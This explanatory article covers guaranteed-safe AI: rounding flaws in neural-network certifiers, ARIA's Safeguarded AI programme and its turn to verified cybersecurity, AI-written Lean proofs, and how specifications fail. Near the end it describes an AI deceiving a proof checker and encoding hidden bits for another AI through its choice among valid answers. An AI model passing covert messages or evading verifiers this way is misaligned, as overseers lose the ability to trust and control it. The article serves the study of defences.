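Murray's remedy keeps the limit L and adds a separate bound on the rounding error for every permitted image. The new certifier rejected all the refuted certificates, and on most networks it approved nearly as many images as before. Murray checked the underlying theory by computer, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python code.

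One could also verify the code itself rather than an idealized network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to do this with general software verifiers had mixed results. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully. Murray notes that certification of the kind described above has since been applied to billion-parameter models, although it proves only that small changes to an input don't change the answer.

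### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safe AI since 2024, through a programme first directed by Dalrymple. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to its main page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's goals have changed considerably.

The first plan included a team to develop specialized AI that would write models and proofs, but ARIA cancelled the competition for this team in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that recent general models had exceeded expectations and that many of the required abilities would probably arrive soon without the programme's help. The £18 million set aside for this work went into software tools for modelling and verification.

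The original programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs. By May 2026, Nora Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely and, in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, turned to making society more resilient instead. She has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

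ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects that would have applied the approach to physical systems, though the first round continues to its scheduled end. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer alternative to giving people general access to powerful models. It assumed that developers might keep high-risk models from open release, but faster progress than expected proved this wrong. The safer alternative reduces risk much less if people can get the same capabilities without it.

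The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explains the choice. An attacker on a network can only send bits to a program, so people can in principle describe every possible attack, which makes this setting much easier to model than a street or a human body. If a proof shows that the program meets its specification for every input, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

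ARIA considers only purely digital attacks, which account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks according to estimates it cites. It excludes deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Even against digital attacks, it lists three ways verified software can fail. The specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real form of attack, or the underlying hardware and software may not behave as the proof assumes. For instance, a compiler can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

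Proofs can be extended to the lower layers, but someone first has to describe those layers exactly. Manufacturers typically specify a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that become apparent only when two implementations behave differently.

ARIA therefore pairs the proofs with attacks. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for review. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a successful precedent. Its verified software withstood attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

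### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification has been rare largely because proofs took so much labour. ARIA cites the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. In a 2025 benchmark, language models with no special training wrote programs that provably met a given specification in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but 27% in Lean, a language for general mathematical proofs.

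Progress since then has been rapid. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, while the proof for CompCert, a well-known verified compiler, is about 100,000 lines.

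Nobody has to trust the AI to rely on such a proof. Finding a proof can require an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to deceive, the checker rejects the proof.

Proof length is therefore becoming much less of an obstacle. But the Riemann hypothesis concerns numbers and functions with exact definitions, so a correct proof of the right statement settles the question. A proof about the delivery robot's brakes also depends on how much grip a wet floor provides, which can't be settled by definition, so an AI could write 17 million correct lines that assume the wrong stopping distance.

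As proofs become easier to produce, people have to spend more of their effort checking the proofs' assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions. In an early example, generative AI helped write Murray's computer-checked theory, while Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

Specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose a specification requires a program to output a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in it requires the output to contain the same items as the input. Missing conditions are harder to spot when the goal is to prevent "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgements in normal situations but diverge from them when a capable system optimizes for it.

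Even with a correct proof, the AI can also choose among acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, the choice of one can carry ten bits of hidden information, perhaps to another AI. Supporters propose accepting only answers that are provably unique. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or refuse, a choice that can carry just one bit. For most practical problems, making the answer unique would require a far more detailed specification.

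### The comparison with training theorems

Verification already has some of the problems that weakened guarantees in reinforcement learning. Schulman and colleagues proved a theorem about an exact, penalized update, but the algorithm they ran, TRPO, uses a sampled update with a KL limit. The certifier Murray tested assumes a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the networks people run round their results. Both substitutes usually behaved well, for reasons the theorems don't cover. TRPO improved on many tasks because they were easier than the worst case, and normally trained classifiers kept their certificates because their rounding errors happened to be small.

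Unmeasured assumptions are another shared weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can then dispute them. But the theorems behind TRPO and CPO also stated their assumptions, and people routinely ran the algorithms without checking whether the assumptions held. Li and colleagues' theorem for language models requires a limit on divergence in every context the model could reach, but the program checks only the contexts in its batch. A monitor that covers only the situations a robot has already encountered has the same limitation.

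TRPO's training went ahead even though its bound allowed a loss far greater than any update could cause, but a verifier whose bounds are too loose rejects systems that are actually safe. Murray found that GPUPoly, an existing verifier that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers in single precision. Users of such a verifier lose the benefits of the safe systems it rejects, but they don't get a false sense of safety.

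The main reason not to judge guaranteed safe AI by the record of reinforcement learning is that a verifier checks the AI's plans before it acts and blocks any that lack a proof. As with safety filters, training problems such as noisy gradients can make the AI less useful but can't invalidate the proof. A training theorem provides no such check, so nothing in the theory stopped the agent when CPO broke its cost limits in the Safety Gym retest.

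The protection lasts only as long as people accept the verifier's rejections. A company whose verifier rejects most of its profitable plans will be tempted to relax the specification or narrow the range of events in the world model. Designers of driving systems have already weakened their guarantees for a similar reason.

A verifier also accepts anything that is safe according to its model, even if it is dangerous in reality. The certifier approved Murray's altered network on 9,549 images, at least 24 of them wrongly, and did the same calculations it would have done for a network that never rounded.
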